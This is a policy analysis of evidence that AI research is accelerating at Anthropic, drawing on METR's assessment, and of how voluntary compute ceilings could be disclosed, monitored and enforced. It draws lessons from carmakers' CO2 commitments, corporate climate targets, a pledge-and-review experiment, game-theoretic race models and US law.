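METR compared how fast AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies mainly on AECI and covers "well-specified" tasks, which have answers that are easy to check.

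That interval reflects only the statistical uncertainty in one way of analysing the scores. Other choices widen the range.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| An earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
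| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The second and third rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and the fourth from the document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reasons for caution. Scores on tasks that are easy to check may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

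METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Employee survey results are consistent with this but add little. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's time savings don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

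METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the most important finding for tracking a compute trajectory. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If scores rise by an equal amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, doubling the pace takes 225-fold growth a year. If raw compute still grew fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. The calculation is crude, and such a high figure may partly mean that the index overstates progress. But the calculation shows how little a report on raw compute might reveal about a company whose methods are improving quickly.

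Outsiders with only public data would have had trouble seeing this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines by how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. That analysis appeared in April, before Anthropic had trained the newest models in METR's data. According to thezvi, in November someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October made that much harder to argue.

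METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### How much evaluators have been allowed to see

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators" in September, but there appears to be no public account yet of what those evaluators have seen. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from that commitment and began well before it. METR's experience is still the best available guide to how much access a company may give.

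Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, records of algorithmic improvements, staffing figures, internal forecasts and surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, and two Anthropic researchers met its team frequently. But Lorica points out that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic sometimes withheld information it considered too sensitive.

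Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and say which conclusions depended on them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

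That is a reasonable argument against publishing research methods, but a much weaker one against publishing the result of a simple check. If Anthropic had promised to keep growth in training compute below a stated factor, METR could have confirmed whether it did without revealing how the company trained its models, or even how much compute it used.

An evaluator with access can also disagree with the company in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya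 Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November report and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is two years of past progress in one year, which falls within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis and its position on the threshold.

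In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR marks three of the assessments listed on its website as having had no company involvement, and all three examined Chinese models that anyone could download. METR accepts no payment for assessments, but it depends on developers for access to closed models. A developer that disliked a report could decline to take part in the next one.

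The law Amodei proposed in November would change this by requiring companies to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", as WPXI reports. Evaluators with that access could discover projects that nobody mentioned to them, which is the main advantage over a data request. How useful this would be to the public depends on whether the evaluators could publish their findings.

### What developers must report in advance

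The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to announce training plans. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, so a notice can arrive months before the model is finished. The estimate includes compute used to generate training data for the model and may be off by up to 30%.

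Each notice covers one model, and the developer doesn't have to say how large its next one will be. The Commission could estimate a company's growth from successive notices, but only roughly. Suppose a developer reports 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one model and 8 × 10²⁶ for another a year later, a growth factor of 4. If each estimate could be off by up to 30%, the true factor could be anywhere from 2.2 to 7.4. In practice the range is probably narrower, because a developer that uses the same method for both estimates will tend to make similar errors in each.

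The public gets much less information than the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the notices or compute estimates. The Act also protects confidential business information. The public therefore still depends on outside estimates of training compute.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to asking for a trajectory. Developers that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current models. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The tiers mostly describe what models can do, so the estimate is a forecast of capability, not compute. Signatories give the full document containing the estimate to the Commission's AI Office. The public version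 is only a summary and may leave out sensitive commercial information, so outsiders can't count on seeing the dates.

American rules provide less advance notice. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report on new models when they release them, but it doesn't require them to disclose planned training runs. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter on large training runs planned for the following six months. That proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded.

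### A model annual report

A developer that wanted outsiders to check its trajectory could combine these methods in one yearly table, much as listed companies print old and new spending guidance side by side. The example below uses Northfield, the fictional developer that limited the growth of its largest run to fourfold a year. In this example, Northfield has also set limits on capability research and a minimum for safety research. It used 6 billion H100-equivalent hours of compute in 2027, and its auditor estimates the error in each share at 2 percentage points.

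| Measure | Target for 2027 | Outcome | Deviation | Cause | Revised target for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, all stages | At most 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 5% below the limit | A new cluster opened late | At most 1.2 × 10²⁷, lowered from 1.6 × 10²⁷ because capability grew too fast |
| Capability research, in H100-equivalent hours | At most 1.8 billion | 2.0 billion | 11% over | Repeated experiments after a software fault | At most 2.5 billion, lowered from 2.7 billion to recover the excess |
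| Capability research, share of compute in use | At most 30% | 33% | 3 points over | As above | At most 28% |
| Safety research, share of compute in use | At least 10% | 8% | 2 points short | Fewer researchers hired than planned | At least 12% |
| Gain on a capability index, including unreleased models | Forecast of 15 points | 24 points | 9 points above | More efficient training methods | Forecast of 20 points, with a review if the gain passes 10 by June |

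Northfield kept its ceiling on the largest run, but only because a building was late. It exceeded both limits on capability research and explained why, so those targets count as "revised". The shortfall in safety research is no larger than the auditor's margin of error, so Northfield may have met that target. The last row is the reason for lowering the first. Without the last row, a reader would see that Northfield had kept its training runs within the limit, but not that its models had improved 60% more than expected.

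## How have non-binding targets fared in climate policy and the car industry?

AI developers have published voluntary targets for only a few years, so older targets whose deadlines have passed are a useful comparison, and the best-documented ones are in climate policy. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the emissions of new cars, but emissions ended up 9% above the target. About 1,000 companies set emissions targets for 2020, and nearly a third stopped reporting on them before the results were due. A laboratory experiment on climate pledges found clearer evidence that letting participants grade one another raised their pledges than that it raised their contributions.

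### The carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) committed its members to cutting the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars from 185 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008, with an intermediate range of 165 to 170 for 2003. The European Commission accepted the commitment in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999). The Commission and ACEA would monitor progress together. If ACEA missed the target or fell too far behind, the Commission intended to propose a law, unless the causes were outside the carmakers' control. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same commitment for 2009.

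Agreements between competitors can break competition law, but the Commission examined the carmakers' agreement and saw no problem, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*. That is mildly encouraging for AI companies that want to agree on shared limits, although the carmakers had an advantage because the regulator had wanted their agreement.

ACEA reached the intermediate range in 2000, three years early, and by 2003 its average was 163 grams. The joint report for that year, published in the European Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA's Commitment on CO2 Emission Reductions from Passenger Cars* (2005), concluded that ACEA was "fully in line" with its 2008 commitment.

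The intermediate range was too easy to support that conclusion. A steady decline from 185 to 140 grams would have reached 157 by 2003. The range required only 33% to 44% of the total cut in the first 62% of the time. ACEA expected a slow start because new technology takes years to spread across a manufacturer's models and some of it needed better fuel. But slow early progress meant larger annual cuts in the remaining years.

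| Year | ACEA average (g/km) | Cut made that year | Yearly cut then needed to reach 140 by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | – | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 169 | about 3% | 2.1% |
| 2003 | 163 | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 2004 | 161 | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| 2005 | 160 | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| 2006 | 160 | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| 2007 | 157 | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| 2008 | 152 | 3.0% | Target missed by 12 g |

The needed cuts for 2003 and 2004 come from the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2005) and its 2006 successor of the same title. The other needed cuts are calculated the same way. The averages from 2005 onwards come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

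In 2006 the Commission called the widening gap "a cause of concern". By then ACEA had stopped repeating the concluding statement of its earlier reports and promised only its best efforts. Some officials were more pessimistic in private. Just Auto quoted an unnamed Commission source who expected 145 to 148 grams in 2008 and said it was "politically incorrect" to admit it. The actual 2008 figure was higher than that forecast.

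The monitoring reports also came out too late to be much use. The figures for 2004 appeared in August 2006. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009) covered 2005 to 2007 and came out in January 2009, after the target year had ended. The campaign group Transport & Environment had complained earlier, in *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, that official monitoring was regularly late.

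### Why the carmakers fell short

The agreement let ACEA ask for changes if its assumptions proved wrong, for example about fuel quality. But in a joint review of the years to 2003, ACEA and the Commission found that nothing had prevented the carmakers from meeting their commitment, and that technology accounted for nearly all of the reduction in emissions.

Heavier and more powerful cars were probably part of the problem. The average ACEA car gained 12% in mass between 1995 and 2003, which used up some of the gain from better engines. The switch to diesel helped, as diesel's share of ACEA's sales rose from 24% in 1995 to 52% in 2004. With the 1995 mix of fuels, the 2004 average would have been about 166 grams instead of 161, so the switch provided roughly a fifth of the cut. The switch also worried the Commission, because diesel engines emit more of some other pollutants.

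ACEA complained mainly about cost. It called the 140-gram target extremely ambitious, both technically and economically, and said that reaching 120 grams would be prohibitively expensive. Outsiders could not easily check these claims because the joint reports left out individual manufacturers' research plans for competitive reasons. METR faced a similar restriction when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for its assessment.

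### From the agreement to a law

The Commission announced in February 2007, almost two years before the end of the target period, that it would legislate. The resulting regulation of April 2009 set an average of 130 grams for new cars, which applied to 65% of the new fleet in 2012 and to all of it from 2015. It also set a target of 95 grams for 2020. The 130-gram target was not much stricter than the average of about 133 grams that ACEA had indicated its own cars could reach by 2012 through technology.

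Governments had also postponed their own goal. The EU originally wanted an average of 120 grams by 2005, but Transport & Environment (2007) counted three delays. In 2010 the Commission conceded that the EU was unlikely to reach 120 grams by 2012 either.

ACEA's average fell about 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 3.9% a year over the next two years. The Commission thinks manufacturers may have begun preparing for the law, but the financial crisis also changed what people bought, and several governments paid owners to scrap old cars. The crisis and the scrappage payments also helped the Japanese and Korean manufacturers get within 3 grams of their 2009 targets.

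ACEA missed its target but delivered nearly three quarters of the cut it had promised. Some of that reduction would have happened without the target, but nobody knows how much.

The most useful lesson for AI is that a developer that publishes a five-year trajectory should also report how fast it must move in the remaining years to meet its final target, because an easy early milestone can hide a growing problem. Shared targets also need figures for each company. The 140-gram average applied to ACEA as a whole, and the monitoring system could not show how far each manufacturer was from its targets under the new law. An industry-wide limit on perplexity or compute could have the same weakness.

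The carmakers' agreement was much easier to monitor than an AI target would be. From 2002 the official figures came from national data on newly registered cars, and they differed from ACEA's own by only about 1%. Training runs have no public register. Cars also changed slowly. At the planned rate of about 2% a year, ACEA's 9% excess equalled roughly four years of progress. Training compute that grows fivefold a year rises by 9% in less than three weeks, and if a report came out two years late, the developer's largest run would have grown 25-fold in the meantime.

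### How 1,041 companies' targets ended

ACEA's target was hard to drop quietly because the Commission kept publishing the results. Most corporate targets have no outside body doing this. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined companies that had set emissions targets for 2020 and reported them to CDP, which collects environmental data from companies every year.

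The researchers kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%. They then classified each target by the last report that mentioned it.

| Outcome | How the researchers recognised it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The last report gave progress of 100% or the status "achieved" | 633 (60.8%) |
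| Failed | The company still reported the target in 2021 but had not achieved it | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | The last report came before 2021, with the target not yet achieved | 320 (30.7%) |

Many companies had several targets, and the researchers classed a company as "failed" if it had failed any of them. A company counted as "disappeared" only if it had no achieved or failed targets, so one that met an easy target and silently dropped a hard one counted as "achieved". The researchers also excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP. For both reasons, the true share of companies that dropped a target may be higher than 31%.

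Disappearance covers two kinds of behaviour that are separated in the four verdicts. Some companies replaced a target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and others probably dropped it because they expected to fail. The two can be hard to distinguish, as in Finnair's case. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for 2020 did not mention its target for that year. Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. These were more ambitious, but readers could not tell from them what had happened to the 2020 target.

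Many of the companies still reported their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could estimate some of the missing results. Among those that had promised a cut in total emissions, 63% would have missed the target they dropped. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have missed their targets, or 28% instead of 8.5%. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

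### Whether anyone noticed

News media covered 48 of the companies that met their targets but only 3 of the 88 that missed them, and none of the disappearances. Those three companies had all admitted missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 of those acknowledged the miss.

Investors didn't react noticeably either. The researchers looked at share prices and trading over the three days around each release of results. They also checked environmental ratings, the tone of news coverage and shareholder proposals, and found no significant penalty for missing a target. With only 88 companies that missed their targets, the study could have overlooked a small effect, but it should have detected a large, general one.

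Announcing a target, by contrast, brought better environmental ratings and more favourable coverage, though no significant change in the share price. A company could therefore gain from setting a target and lose nothing by dropping it. The companies that were most open about missing their targets may even have done worst. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4% relative to the market in the days around news of their missed targets. Two cases are weak evidence, but they give executives a reason not to publicise a missed target.

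Mandatory disclosure doesn't obviously solve this. In countries that required environmental reporting, a smaller share of companies achieved their targets, because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to openly missing it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have exaggerated their achievements. Companies with more news coverage of their emissions did better, but better performers may attract more coverage.

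Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies still disclosed a climate target in 2025, but considers many of those targets at risk.

The targets that disappeared without announcement are the closest parallel to AI policy, where OpenAI removed its twofold testing trigger without listing this as a key change. AI has no equivalent of CDP, which asks companies the same question every year, so that a missing answer is easy to notice. An outside body could cheaply do this for AI by keeping a dated list of each developer's targets and asking about each target every year until it expired.

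The comparison is more favourable to AI in other respects. Only a few companies train the largest models, and reporters follow them closely. Fortune investigated OpenAI's 20% pledge less than a year after the company made it, and several newspapers noticed when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. But Fortune relied on people inside OpenAI. If a developer exceeded a compute ceiling, journalists might learn of it only if an employee told them.

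### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Unlike field data, an experiment can show what would have happened without public targets, at least for a simplified problem. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether people do more for a common goal when others judge their promises and actions.

In the experiment, 195 students in Germany played in groups of five for real money. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, to keep or contribute. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" cost every member €20. Above 50, the chance of catastrophe fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100 chips. Each student also had a separate €19 that they could not contribute, so nobody could end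 up owing money.

Each chip above 50 cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each student, on top of the €0.05. This is why cooperating was hard:

| Contribution | Cost to the contributor | Expected return to the contributor | Expected return to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black chip, total below 50 | €0.10 | €0.05 | €0.25 |
| Red chip, total below 50 | €1.00 | €0.05 | €0.25 |
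| Red chip, total above 50 | €1.00 | €0.45 | €2.25 |

Each student got €24 if everyone contributed all their chips and €14.50 if nobody contributed any. But a student who kept all 20 chips while the other four gave all of theirs could expect €30.50, leaving the others with €15 each on average. Each group had only 25 black chips, so it couldn't avoid catastrophe without the expensive red ones.

Each student first proposed a target for the group, and the median became the target. Each then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two stages. Everyone could see all the figures, and neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, the students also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's payment.

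Review clearly raised both proposed targets and pledges. The average proposed target was 79 chips without review and about 92 when grading took place after the pledges or at the end. Contributions changed much less, and grading after the pledges or between the two stages had no significant effect on them. When students knew that grading would come at the end, they contributed 19% more on average, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but it was only borderline statistically significant. With nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment was too small to distinguish a moderate benefit from chance.

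In every version, the average contribution was below the average pledge, which was below the target. Low pledges predicted contributions better than high ones did, because students who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

When students graded each other straight after making their pledges, those who pledged more got better grades. When they graded at the end, a higher pledge led to a worse grade for the same contribution, because the student had fallen further short of it. Companies with emissions targets were mostly judged in the first way, with praise at the announcement and little attention at the deadline.

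One or two free riders could ruin a group. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free riders as students who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the 6 least successful averaged 1.7 per group. Other members gave less in the second stage in response. A voluntary limit on AI would face the same danger if one leading developer refused to join.

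The game is closer to AI than to climate policy in group size, since the number of leading developers is nearer to five than to the number of countries. Its black chips resemble a slack ceiling, which a developer gives up almost nothing by accepting. But the students could see every contribution exactly, and no AI developer can see its rivals' training runs that precisely. The students also weren't competing for customers. A free rider in the game only kept its chips, whereas an AI developer that ignored a shared limit could take business and staff from those that observed it. Both differences suggest that pledge and review would work less well for AI than it did in the laboratory.

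### The Paris reporting cycle

Barrett and Dannenberg modelled their game on the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each country sets its own pledge for cutting emissions. Article 13 requires countries to report their progress. Experts review the reports, and other governments can discuss them. Under Article 14, countries assess every five years whether their combined efforts are enough to meet the agreement's temperature goal. Even before Paris, analysts predicted that the pledges would not be enough to limit warming to 2 °C, and countries may also do less than they pledged.

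The agreement treats these two shortfalls separately. A country can keep a pledge that is too weak, or break one that would have been adequate. AI developers could likewise check whether each company kept to its own ceiling and, separately, whether all the ceilings together would slow progress enough for safety work to keep up.

Countries also used different units in their Paris pledges, which makes it hard to tell whether similar countries are making similar sacrifices. Some pledged cuts in total emissions, others in emissions relative to the size of their economy, and others relative to a forecast of what they would otherwise have emitted. AI companies would have the same problem if one limited its largest training run, another its share of research compute and a third its log-perplexity.

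The five-year stocktake cycle is the part least suited to AI. Power stations and factories last for decades, so national emissions rarely change drastically between two stocktakes. Training compute growing fivefold a year would increase 3,125-fold in five years. Reviews of AI pledges would have to take place every few months, or before each new frontier model, to influence developers' decisions before they were made.

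## When does a non-binding ceiling change what a developer does?

A ceiling on compute growth is likely to slow a developer only if four conditions hold: the ceiling is lower than the growth the developer would otherwise choose, rivals observe a similar limit, others notice a breach in time to respond, and a breach carries some penalty. No limit that AI companies had adopted by November 2026 clearly meets all four. Rivalry is the hardest problem, because a company that slows alone may lose business to its competitors, while an agreement to slow together may break antitrust law.

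### Setting the ceiling low enough

A developer knows its own plans and outsiders don't, so it can easily promise a ceiling it never expected to reach, especially when chip and power shortages already limit its growth. An auditor could check for this by comparing the ceiling with the internal compute plan the developer had before choosing it.

A slack ceiling, one set above the growth a developer expects, can still limit a sudden acceleration. Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, expects to triple its largest training run and promises at most to quadruple it. If it then raises enough money for a sixfold increase, the ceiling starts to matter, but only if Northfield keeps to it when that means giving up a larger run. Years of compliance while the ceiling was slack are little evidence that it would.

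### Two labs under the same ceiling

Suppose Northfield has one rival, Eastbrook, and both promise to keep to the same ceiling. The table gives invented monthly payoffs, with Northfield's first. If both labs keep to the ceiling, they avoid the cost and danger of a race. If only one exceeds it, that lab takes customers from the other.

| | Eastbrook keeps the ceiling | Eastbrook exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
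| **Northfield keeps the ceiling** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Northfield exceeds it** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Northfield gains 2 by exceeding the ceiling, whether Eastbrook stays within it (10 instead of 8) or exceeds it (5 instead of 3). Eastbrook is in the same position, so both exceed the ceiling and get 5 each, although both would prefer the 8 they would each get if both stayed within it.

Restraint becomes stable if the penalty for a breach is more than 2. With a penalty of 3, each lab does better by keeping the ceiling whatever its rival does: it gets 8 rather than 7 if the rival also keeps it, and 3 rather than 2 if the rival breaches. If others discover only some breaches, the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery must be more than 2. A penalty of 3 therefore deters only if the chance of discovery is above two thirds, while a penalty of 10 deters at anything above 20%.

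Damage to reputation may work differently, because people are likely to blame a company more for breaking a promise that its rival kept. Suppose a breach lowers a lab's payoff by 3 only when the other lab keeps the ceiling. Northfield then keeps the ceiling as long as it expects Eastbrook to do the same. If it expects Eastbrook to breach, it breaches too, because its payoff is 5 rather than 3. Restraint and racing are therefore both stable, and a rumour that one lab has started a larger run could end the restraint.

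The threat of a race can also deter a breach, even without a penalty. Suppose the ceiling has 12 months left, and each lab will abandon it if it discovers that the other has. A lab that keeps to the ceiling earns 8 a month, or 96 in total. A lab that secretly breaches it earns 10 a month until it is discovered and 5 a month afterwards, which totals less than 96 only if the breach is discovered within 7.2 months. With three months left, the breach would have to be discovered within 1.8 months. A fixed end date therefore weakens the ceiling, because each lab has reason to breach near the end, and to do so before the other.

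### A race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends this problem to three labs. Each chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research during the same "takeoff period" as in Gan's work on risk ceilings. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one third if all three are level.

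A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle for a racing lab = (labs × discount rate) + (head-start advantage × rivals × prize's share of industry value)

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a head-start advantage of 7.5% a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month (3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5). The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab considers only a third of the danger that its speed creates. A rule that slowed all three labs equally would not change who won the prize, so its hurdle would be only 0.25% a month.

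| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the fourth row is close to a complete stop. It maximises the labs' joint payoff without counting what customers would lose by waiting, so it isn't a policy recommendation. The version that caps the delay at 12 months is more realistic and still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

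The number of rivals also changes the baseline. A 15% cap on capability research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would not constrain labs in the two-lab race but would severely limit them in the three-lab one.

If only one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals cut their shares from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Gan presents this as a weakness of acting alone, but one lab is only a third of the industry. Most of the benefit comes from the lab's own restraint, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. So the model is weak evidence that other companies will follow a good example.

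All of these numbers rest on assumptions, including the same 18 months and 75% as in Gan's work on risk ceilings. Gan assumed the size of the prize and then set the head-start advantage so that racing labs would spend 50% on research, so the model isn't evidence that real companies are racing. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of the head-start advantage produces the assumed race. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and a racing lab's hurdle is 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times.

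Gan also finds an alternative to a shared ceiling. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would probably publish late and keep their best methods private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

### Noticing a breach in time

Governments that agreed to pause AI development would have to worry about secret breaches too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

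Both countries then agree to stop capability research for 36 months, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A country that begins a secret programme later in the pause has more compute for it. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months by month 24, although the gap in capability hasn't changed.

Gan assumes that each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer from the other gets 3.2, and the country that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Inspections have to make cheating unprofitable on average before the follower can catch up:

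detections needed per month = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ catch-up time = 0.383 ÷ catch-up time

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit. Neither country will therefore pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, detections per month, which is the rate at which inspectors would find evidence if one country were cheating.

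| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Detections needed per month | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months and monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the monitoring cost extends that limit to month 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible. Cooperation is also impossible at the original cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. If both countries make a verified commitment to do the same safety research, the agreement becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.

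Compute growth has a large effect on these dates. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end in month 10.9. An agreement that also limited the countries' stocks of chips should therefore last longer.

The dates are only illustrative, because the payoffs and the calibration are assumed. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the takeoff model, cooperation is possible only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. The standard for monitoring is also low, because 68% of secret breaches would still succeed. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 detections a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. But being overtaken may be less serious than the game assumes, because in the calibration a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still reach the end of the takeoff period first.

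Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so companies would have less time than countries to respond to a breach. A yearly report might reveal the breach only after the company responsible had pulled ahead. Larsen and Dean's proposal for disclosures about every two weeks suits such short gaps much better.

### What a breach could cost under existing law

Several American laws can give a voluntary statement some legal force, but none sets a limit on compute growth.

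| Law | What it covers | Would it reach a missed growth ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and false statements about them | Only if the ceiling is in the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from 2027 | Probably on the same condition |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Similar duties, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | On the same condition, with an auditor to check |
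| Consumer-protection law | Misleading claims that matter to customers | Rarely |
| Securities law | False statements that matter to investors | Rarely, unless the statement was false when made |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the law, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must review those frameworks every year, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. They must also comply with them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework.

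A developer that wrote a compute ceiling into its framework could therefore break SB 53 by exceeding it, but normally not by exceeding a ceiling announced in a blog post. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Faster compute growth isn't such an incident. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can be penalised for ignoring a ceiling in the framework but not for revising it.

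The penalty is small for a company the size of Anthropic. The maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every half hour. A finding that a company broke its own safety framework could hurt it much more than the fine by damaging its reputation.

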